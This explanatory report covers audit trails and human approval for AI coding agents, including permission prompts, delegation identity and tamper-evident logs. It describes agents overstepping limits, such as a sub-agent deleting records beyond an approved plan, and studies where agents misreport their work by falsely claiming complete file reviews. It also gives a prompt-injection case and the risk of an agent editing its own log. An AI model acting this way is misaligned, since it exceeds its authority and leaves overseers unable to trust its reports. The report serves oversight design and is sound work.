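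Separate identities can also give people powers they shouldn't have. Suppose an intern who can't delete customers asks B to delete one. If the customer system checks only B's permissions, the deletion goes through. This is the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The log may then contain only B's name, "sub-agent-b", and not the intern's.

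A delegation token can combine the two approaches. The service allows an action only if both the person and the agent are permitted to take it, and it logs both names. The intern's request would fail because the intern lacks permission, and B's attempt to change prices for Dana would fail because B lacks it. Besanson's design includes a similar principle, "authority intersection", and McGuinness recommends checking the subject and the current actor together for sensitive access.

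This seems the best default for agents that can change or delete shared data. It keeps the limit that Thareja and colleagues want and adds the missing name. The company must still manage the agents' identities, but it can reduce the work by keeping one lasting record for each kind of agent and issuing short-lived credentials for each task. If an older system accepts only one name, running the agent as the user may be safer, provided another log links each agent session to the user's account.

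Some agents run when no user is present. If a nightly job starts B, there may be no person to name in the `sub` claim, and B acts on its own behalf. Naming whoever set up the job could suggest that this person asked for that run. It would be clearer to record B as the subject and keep the person's name with the standing permission that allows the job.

The combined method would have made the log entry correct but would not have prevented E7, because Dana and B would both have had permission to delete customers.

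### Authorship marks in code repositories

Programmers have long needed to record several contributors to one change. Most use Git, which stores changes as commits. Suppose B had saved its script in the company's repository before running it:

```
Author:     Dana <dana@company.example>
Committer:  Dana <dana@company.example>

    Add script to remove duplicate customers

    Co-authored-by: Agent B <agent-b@company.example>
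```

A Git commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who created the commit. They differ when, for instance, a project maintainer applies a patch that a contributor sent by email. Git normally takes both names from settings on the computer and doesn't check them. If B worked on Dana's laptop with her settings, Dana would be named as both author and committer even though she wrote none of the change.

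Some coding agents add a trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message, with the name of the tool. A trailer is ordinary text that a person can delete, forget to include or add by hand, so a missing trailer doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

GitHub, a widely used host for Git repositories, also keeps an audit log of events on its platform. The log's `actor_is_agent` field marks the actor as an AI agent, and its `agent_session_id` field identifies the agent's session.

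| Mark | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer | The writer of a change from whoever committed it | A person from an agent using that person's settings |
| Trailer with a tool's name | Commits that declare AI help from those that don't | The agent's lines from the person's, or a suggestion from a decision |
| `actor_is_agent` | An agent that GitHub recognises from other actors | Dana from an agent that uses her credentials |
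| `agent_session_id` | One agent session from another | Actions Dana asked for from actions the agent chose |

The audit-log fields are stronger evidence than a trailer because the platform, not the commit's author, writes them. But GitHub can mark only the agents it can recognise. If B pushed the script from Dana's laptop with her key, GitHub would attribute the push to Dana. The session identifier is useful mainly because a reviewer can use it to look up what Dana asked for, if the company still has the session's trace.

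None of these marks records a person's judgement. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) found from GitHub's documentation that even for a code review, the audit log shows that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change.

In the case of the 212 customers, the most useful part of the commit would be the script, because it would contain the surname and postcode rule. A reviewer could compare that rule with the plan Dana approved, whoever's name was in the author field.

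## What a recorded approval proves

At E4 the trail might contain the entry "plan approved, Dana, 14:05". A reader could take this to mean that Dana pressed the button, saw what she was approving, understood it, or accepted responsibility for the result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dana pressed the button | An event linked to her login and to that one prompt | A setting or a program answered for her |
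| She saw the action | A copy of the screen, and how long it was up | She was looking at something else |
| She understood it | A correct answer about the effect, or a change she made to the plan | She understood the command but not its consequences |
| She accepted responsibility | A statement of what pressing the button meant | She had no real power to refuse |

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) uses the term "ritual review" for approval that no longer depends on the reviewer's understanding. It separates authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision involves and how it could go wrong. Dana had the capacity to judge A's plan, which was one sentence long. If the software had instead asked her to approve `python3 cleanup.py`, she would have learned almost nothing from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your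 Files* (2026) gives nearly the same example, a routine-looking prompt for `python3 setup.py` that authorises whatever code the script contains. Such uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed.

### The tester study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. Its "auto mode" replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two.

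Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

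| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals for blocked commands and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement between tester and classifier. Subtraction gives the other counts. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

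Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position, so testers with long sessions may have differed from the others.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command wiped it, so a developer on a live system might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too. The 13.6% figure would be reassuring only if developers behaved very differently from the testers.

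In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because if 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. They are concerning only alongside the tester study, which shows what people do when they should refuse a command.

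Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so the same people can be willing to refuse. Other evidence suggests that many don't read permission requests at all. In the screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

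Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule, like Omar's in E1, that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends such rules because otherwise a script could bypass the classifier.

### How far an approval shifts the odds

A reviewer who finds an approval in the trail wants to know how much safer it makes the command look. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and that people approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones and 97% of the rest. Out of 100,000 commands:

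- 1,000 are dangerous, and people approve 864 of them;
- 99,000 are safe, and people approve 96,030 of them;
- so people approve 96,894 in all, of which 864, or 0.89%, are dangerous.

The approval lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.89%. An approval multiplies the odds of danger by the approval rate for dangerous commands divided by the rate for safe ones, here 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89. A ratio of 1 would mean the approval carried no information. After 50 prompts, when testers let through about 95% of dangerous commands, the ratio is 0.98.

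A refusal is more informative than an approval. People would refuse 136 dangerous commands and 2,970 safe ones, so 4.4% of refused commands would be dangerous, more than four times the starting rate. A trail that stores only approvals therefore omits the more useful decisions.

The 86.4% in this calculation comes from paid testers, while the 97% comes from ordinary users and covers all prompts, not just safe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers approved safe commands. If that rate were 99%, their approvals would be slightly better evidence than calculated, and at 90% they would be slightly worse. The 1% is an assumption, but the ratio doesn't depend on it.

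The classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands in the earlier article and let 11% of dangerous ones through in the tester study. By the same calculation, its approval would lower a 1% risk to about 0.11%. This estimate also combines figures from different samples, and probably from different versions of the classifier. Still, a line in the trail that reads "classifier allowed" may well be better evidence that a command was safe than one that reads "user allowed", though it is no evidence that a person decided.

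### Prompts that show the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in the same people. Its leading example resembles E7. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed. The request is unacceptable because of how the agent made the file, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show.

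Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The fourth column below shows the result of the earlier calculation for each pair of approval rates.

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | A 1% risk becomes | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
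| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quotes the user's original restriction, lists the pending action and explains their combined effect in one sentence, with links to the evidence. Dana would hardly need to open the script if she saw a message such as "You approved matching on email address. This script also deletes 212 records that match only on surname and postcode."

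Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the consequence view.

The approvals in this table are probably better evidence than approvals at work, because a volunteer who sees a bad request half the time has much more reason to keep checking than a developer who sees one in a hundred. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

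Better prompts also take more time. The consequence view took about 17 seconds longer than the short description, so a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend nearly half an hour more on them. Participants rated it as considerably more work and refused slightly more safe requests with it. It also requires people to trust the software's summary. If the summary omitted the surname rule, Dana would make the same mistake with more confidence.

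### A duty to check, and no record of checking

When a company buys a coding agent, the contract usually makes the customer responsible for checking its output. Farrag and Saber looked for any record that would show a customer had checked the output.

They archived 121 documents: the documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a code change through nine events: task assignment, plan approval, authorship, opening a pull request (a proposal to merge the change), automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. At each event they asked about five dimensions:

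- authority, or who may act;
- execution, or who acted and under which identity;
- verification, or who has to check, and whether the software makes them;
- consequence, or who answers for the output under the contract;
- record, or what evidence of the event remains.

The records show that events happened and often who caused them. The documentation did not describe a record, for any of the 36 combinations of tool and event, that the person responsible for checking had done so. For example, GitHub by default does not run automated workflows on an agent's pull request until a user with write access clicks a button to approve them. The workflows then run whether or not that user has read the code.

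Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature in which an agent scores the risk of a pull request and approves it if the score is below a limit the user set earlier. That approval goes into the record much as a person's would. GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot in September 2026, switched off by default. A company may use either feature sensibly, but its records then need to show that the approver was software and who set the limit.

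A second person, who didn't know the first coder's answers, repeated part of the classification, judging whether each mechanism forces a check and whether a person performs it. The two coders agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions. The two disagreements concerned the same mechanism, and the second coder had good reason to disagree, because the archived page behind the first coder's answer had failed to download.

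The study's central claim is that something is missing, and such claims are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber listed eight other absences, and later readers refuted five by finding the missing statement in the archive. The central claim survived several full readings, but Farrag and Saber advise readers to judge it with those five errors in mind. The claim is also only about documents. The study didn't look at what companies do, and a customer may well keep its own evidence of review.

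A more basic objection is that checking can't usefully be recorded. Reading leaves no trace, and a company that forces people to produce one, such as by ticking an "I have read this" box, may get evidence of compliance instead of judgement. The objection is right about understanding, which no log can capture directly. It is less convincing about the other claims in the table at the start, where some records that are fairly easy to keep would help.

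### Recording the prompt and the answer

The cheapest improvement is to record who or what gave permission. Some coding agents already do. In the monitoring documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic lists six possible sources for a permission decision:

| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes" once, or allowed access for the session |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "don't ask again", which saves a rule |
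| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering |
| `hook` | A script that runs at a set point in the agent's work decided |
| `config` | A setting, saved rule or earlier permission decided, without a prompt |

This distinguishes approval by a person's click from approval by a rule, which the database log in Dana's case could not do. It also distinguishes silence from approval, since an unanswered prompt counts as a rejection with its own label. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), an independent guide to OpenAI's coding agent, describes a simpler field that shows whether a decision came from the user or the configuration.

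But `config` can mean a company policy, a personal rule, a command-line option or a tool that needs no permission, and the event doesn't identify which. Omar's rule would appear as `config`, without his name. The labels also change meaning with the type of session. When an interactive user chooses "don't ask again", only that choice is labelled `user_permanent`, and later commands under the saved rule are labelled `config`. When another program runs Claude Code, the later commands are labelled `user_permanent` too, so a reviewer who didn't know this could mistake each one for a separate approval by the user.

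Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, lists a separate field for the auto mode classifier's verdict, but the source of the decision is still `config`. As auto mode spreads, more of the approvals in company logs will come from a model, and a reviewer who checks only the source field will not be able to tell them from approvals made by a rule that a person wrote.

Claude Code can also record how long it waited for an answer. A very short wait shows that Dana can't have read a long script, but a long wait doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have been away from her desk. The timing is part of a tracing feature that is off by default, as is the recording of commands and prompts.

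To support the claim that Dana saw the action, the company has to keep what the prompt displayed. A log of the command covers only part of that and may be incomplete. One Claude Code option cuts each recorded argument at 512 characters, so if sub-agent B wrote its script to a file, the log could omit the surname rule. Another option keeps up to 60 KB. The permission step may also rewrite the command before it runs, so the trail needs both the approved version and the one that ran. Hossain and colleagues go further and have the software tie each approval to the exact arguments the person reviewed.

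Full recording has its own drawbacks. The stored text may include passwords and customer data, and timing every click also monitors staff. A reasonable compromise is to record the source of every decision but save the full screen only for actions that delete, publish or pay for something.

### Stating what a signature means

21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, requires a signed record to include the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The record must also contain the signer's printed name and the date and time of signing. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means.

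In the clean-up, Dana's entry at E4 would read "approval: match on email, keep the newer record". If she had only looked over the plan for a colleague, it would read "review". Omar's entry would read "permission: any Python script", so no later reader could mistake it for a decision to delete customers. The link to the record would keep Dana's signature on A's plan from appearing under B's script.

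Stating what an approval means takes little effort and settles what the signer was asked to take on, but it doesn't show that she read or understood anything. The statement also loses its effect when it is used too often. If a company put "I have reviewed this and take responsibility" next to a button that its developers press 100 times a day, the statement would usually be untrue, and everyone involved would know it. Companies should use this wording only on the few approvals that people have time to consider.

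### Meaningful human involvement

Under European data protection law, the rules for a decision depend partly on how much a person contributed to it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision.

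Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, human oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record in its risk assessment how much people are involved and at what stage.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tests this kind of oversight on an agent that services loans and proposes freezing accounts. One employee reviews 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book argues that the lender remains accountable under the GDPR whatever she approves, even if people tend to blame her as the person closest to the decision. It also argues that her approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. According to the book,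 no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

To show that a reviewer was meaningfully involved, a company could document her powers and training, the information on her screen, her daily workload and how often she overruled the agent. How often she overruled it is hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who never overrules the agent may not be paying attention, or the agent may be making good decisions.

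A company could settle this with planted cases, occasionally swapping the text of a prompt, as in the tester study, and counting how often its own staff noticed. That would give it both approval rates from one group of people, which Anthropic's published figures don't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends evaluating oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, since an approval button shows none of this. Staff may resent being tested, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted cases, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

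### Approving plans instead of steps

The other remedy is to ask less often and about something people can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show one line of raw command. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans. But the odds calculation can't yet be done for plans, because some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, and Anthropic hasn't planted a dangerous plan to see how many users would catch it.

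Dana's approval of the plan is good evidence that she chose the email rule, much better evidence than a click on `python3 cleanup.py` would have been. But nothing made the script follow the plan. An approved plan protects people only if someone or something compares the later steps with it and asks for approval again when they differ. Plans also leave details undecided, such as what "older" means.

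Reviewing the finished work isn't enough either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a coding agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it produces. A developer could review every line of B's script after E7, and the customers would still be gone. The paper also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. An interruption is a human decision, often a better-considered one than an approval, so the trail should record it just as carefully.

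However a company asks for approval, it must not treat the answer as covering more than the person agreed to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software shouldn't treat ten approvals as standing permission. Anthropic's classifier makes a related mistake. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of those cases, it had detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Dana's "remove duplicate customer records" could be misread in the same way as approval for the 212, so the trail should store the words of an approval together with the plan they answered.

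## Whether the record itself can be trusted

Suppose the trail contains everything it should about the clean-up, including Dana's approval, agent A's plan and sub-agent B's script. A reviewer who had no part in the work reads it months later. Before she relies on an entry, such as the one for E6, she needs to ask about four properties:

| Property | Question about the entry for E6 | What helps to answer it |
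|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Who wrote it? | A digital signature |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | A hash chain or a Merkle tree |
| Completeness | Are any entries missing? | A hash kept elsewhere, and other systems' logs |
| Truth | Was it right when written? | The script itself, and records from independent sources |

An entry can have one of these properties and lack another. If the entry for E6 stated that B's script matched on email only, it would be false even if its signature were valid and nobody had changed it for years.

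Few agent systems seem to offer even the first two. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system only logs from traces that are protected against later changes. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared include no mention of signing or tamper evidence, so a reader has to trust whoever stores the trace.

### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

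In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous entry's hash. The software hashes E4 first, with nothing before it. It then adds E4's hash to the record of E5 and hashes the two together, and does the same for E6 and E7. With invented four-character hashes, the chain could look like this:

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | Dana approves: match on email, keep the newer record | none | 3f9a |
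| E5 | A passes the scripting to B | 3f9a | c207 |
| E6 | B's script matches on email, or on surname and postcode | c207 | 81de |
| E7 | The script deletes 1,240 records as Dana | 81de | 5b64 |

Suppose someone edits E6 in December to read "matches on email". When the reviewer recalculates its hash, she gets a913, but E7 still contains 81de. She knows that something changed after the software wrote E7, but she can't tell from the mismatch what E6 used to contain or who edited it.

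The chain alone doesn't reveal every problem:

- **A rewritten chain.** Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate the later hashes too. The entries then fit together, but the last hash is no longer 5b64.
- **A missing tail.** If E7 disappears, E4 to E6 still fit together.
- **An entry never written.** If nothing recorded E6, E7 would follow E5 in a valid chain.
- **A false entry.** The software hashes a wrong statement in the same way as a correct one.

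If an outside party holds the latest hash, 5b64, the reviewer can detect the rewritten chain and the missing tail. She still can't detect the other two problems, because 5b64 depends only on what the software wrote at the time.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a stronger chain for a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer shares a secret key with a trusted machine and uses it to authenticate each entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Someone who takes over the computer after E7 finds only the next key and can't work backwards to the earlier ones, so any replacement for E4 to E7 would fail the trusted machine's check.

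This design can't protect entries written after the takeover. It can reveal deletions but not prevent them, and it reveals them only once the computer contacts the trusted machine. These limits matter for agents because an agent may run on the same computer as the software that logs it, with the same rights.

### Proving one entry among a million

Hash chains are inconvenient for proving a single entry. To show that E6 belongs to the chain that ends in a given hash, a company has to supply every link after it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof could take 800 MB for a random event in a log of 80 million events. Their own design, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

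A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. For the four entries:

1. The software hashes each record separately, which gives h4, h5, h6 and h7.
2. It hashes h4 and h5 together to get a left-hand hash, and h6 and h7 together to get a right-hand one.
3. It hashes those two together to get the top hash.

To prove that E6 is in the log, the company gives the reviewer the record of E6, h7 and the left-hand hash. She hashes the record to get h6, combines it with h7 to get the right-hand hash, and combines that with the left-hand hash. If the result matches the top hash she already holds, E6 is in the log exactly as she received it. She doesn't need to see any other entry.

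This proof took two hashes for a log of four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and so one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs of the certificates that identify websites. In its example, a log grows from four entries to seven, and one hash that covers the three new entries is enough to show that the first four haven't changed. For a million entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

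Somebody still has to ask for these proofs because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. A company could also show one version of its log to an auditor and another to a customer, with valid proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the top hashes they have received, or that the log's operator publish them.

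### Signatures and outside witnesses

Anyone can calculate a hash, so a hash doesn't identify an author. Only someone with a private key can create a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

The company therefore has to decide who holds the key. If B could use it, a valid signature on E6 would not show whether B or the logging software wrote the entry. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so an agent can't forge the record of its own actions.

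But Dana's company might run that platform, and after an incident it might have reason to change the record. An outside witness addresses this. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an IETF standard for such witnesses, written mainly for software suppliers. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to a log that only grows, and returns a receipt that proves the statement is in the log.

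Dana's company could register the top hash of its trail every evening. Nobody could then edit E6 in December without creating a conflict with the November receipt. But E4 to E7 took less than half an hour, so a change made that afternoon, before the hash was registered, would leave no conflict. Registering a hash before each large deletion would close most of that gap. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), another IETF draft, adds signatures from other parties who check a log. These parties may also keep a copy, which would help if the company's own copy disappeared.

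Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." If the company registers a false statement, the receipt proves that the company made it.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common log format for AI agents that combines several of these methods. The August version requires 12 fields in every entry. For E7 they could contain:

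| Fields | Content for E7 |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `timestamp` | A unique identifier; 12 November, 14:32:07 |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | Sub-agent B and its software version |
| `session_id` | The session in which B worked |
| `action_type`, `action_detail` | A tool call; the tool's name and a hash of its parameters |
| `outcome` | Success |
| `trust_level` | How thoroughly anyone has verified B's identity, from L0 to L4 |
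| `record_phase` | Whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | The previous entry and its hash |

The last two fields form a hash chain for each session. The closing entry contains a hash of the whole session, and Sharif advises companies to store that hash in a separate system that only accepts additions. Signatures are optional.

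The August version added `record_phase` because an entry written after an action can't prove that anything checked the action beforehand. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, the draft requires one entry before any change to outside data and another after it. At E7, the first entry would have existed while all 1,240 customers were still in the table.

The draft is much less useful for recording human decisions. Its `decision` entry type is only for autonomous decisions by the agent, and one of the suggested values is "approve". In the draft's sample log, an "approve" entry precedes a £500 payment, and no person appears anywhere. If Dana's company used the format, a reviewer who searched for approvals would find the ones made by software but miss Dana's.

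People appear in two places. An optional `human_override` field identifies someone who intervened in an agent's action and records what the agent would otherwise have done. An `escalation` entry can name a person the agent referred a question to. If A had escalated its plan to Dana, the log would show that A asked her, but it has no entry type for her approval. The company could add its own field, but other companies' software wouldn't look for it. By contrast, Kuehlewind and Birkholz's auditing architecture has a record type for what people ask and approve.

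Neither format is a standard. Sharif, who works for a security company, submitted the draft as an individual. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless he renews it.

### Who should write the entries

The draft lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest trust levels. It recommends that a separate component keep the log at higher levels, because an agent that records itself could leave something out without anyone noticing. Separate recording makes sense at every level for actions that delete, publish or pay, because a weakly verified agent is hardly more likely to record its own actions reliably than a well verified one.

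The software around the agent is well placed to do the recording because it runs every tool call and can write an entry whether or not the model's output mentions the call. It should run under an account that the agent can't use, since otherwise the agent could edit the log as easily as any other file.

This software can't record everything either. At E7 it might record only the command `python3 cleanup.py`, and the customer system would record only the deletions. A company needs entries from both, plus a copy of the script as it ran. If the two logs disagree about how many records were deleted, the reviewer learns that at least one is wrong, which she couldn't learn from a hash or a signature.

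Leaving the agent out could lose information nobody else has, such as the options it rejected. A company should keep the agent's explanation and treat it like a witness statement. It may be correct and can suggest where to look, but investigators should check it against other evidence.

### How well agents report their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, the user normally sees a summary that the agent wrote. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, in which the agents' software recorded 355,942 tool calls as they happened.

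The summaries referred to about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name broad types of action, such as reading or writing a file. Some omission is reasonable, since a list of 60 tool calls would be of little use to most readers. But the summaries covered about as much when the session later needed human correction as when it didn't, so a user can't treat a thin summary as a warning.

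The study also tested whether summaries resembled the agent's original plan more than its actual work. In general they didn't, but they became more like the plan as the work departed from it. That pattern would be dangerous in Dana's case, where a summary close to the plan would describe matching by email. But the measure is too coarse to show that this would happen. It compares sequences of six action types, so a script with the email rule would look identical to one with the wider rule.

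Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim in the summaries, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those claims and the human coder accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts and don't estimate how often the summaries were false.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports more directly. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. Software then checked the tool calls to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened even if the agent had seen only one distinctive line of it.

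| Result | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested. All the tasks were file reviews, so the percentages may not apply to other work, such as a database clean-up. A model judged whether each report disclosed the unread files, but the count of those files came directly from the tool calls.

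Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. If B had told A that it followed the approved plan, A might have repeated this in its report to Dana without checking it.

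Agents' accounts of their reasons have a similar weakness. One way to test these accounts is to put a hint in a question and check whether models that use the hint mention it in their written reasoning. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging study, in which models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than other models, but the study tested only one type of hint on one benchmark.

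*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared what agents concluded in their reasoning with what they then did. It found that the rate of mismatches varied about tenfold, depending on whether software guessed the conclusion from free text or read it from an explicit label. A company that wants B's stated matching rule on record should therefore require it in a fixed field. The field would still contain only B's statement, but software could compare it with both the plan and the script.

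Transcripts need checking too, since reviewers in 2026 found some agent transcripts inaccurate in places.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

Keeping the entries takes little time or storage. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds per entry. A busy agent producing 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 GB in a year, before compression. Storing full content would take more space. If each entry included 60 KB of text, the larger limit in Claude Code's logging options, the total would be about 219 GB a year, which still fits on an ordinary laptop.

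Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, and interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring at least six months for high-risk systems. A customer whose record the script wrongly deleted in November might not notice until she tries to renew a contract the following autumn. If the company kept its logs for only six months, it could no longer find out what had happened to her record.

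However, privacy law can require a company to delete parts of the record. A full transcript of the clean-up could include the names, addresses and postcodes of all 1,240 customers. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. If Maria asks for her data to be erased, the company has to look in the trail as well as in the customer table.

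Sharif's draft deals with this by banning raw inputs and outputs from the log. Each entry contains only their hashes, and a company that wants to keep the text must put it in a separate store with its own access controls. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Birkholz and colleagues likewise allow a company to register only the hash of a sensitive statement, which is sensible when nobody can edit the outside log.

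But a hash doesn't always hide the data. The postcodes in Dana's table have four digits, so a program could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it. It stores that value with the text, and once it deletes both, guessing no longer works.

Hashes alone are also poor evidence of what happened. The draft's entry for E7 would prove that a script presented later is the one that ran, but if the company had deleted the script, nobody could read the surname rule from its hash. The most useful evidence here contains little personal data. The plan and the script mention columns, not customers, so the company could keep them for years and delete the customer rows much sooner. Dana's approval does identify her. Sharif recommends using a pseudonym or role for people in the log, but someone then has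 to keep the list that links Dana to hers.

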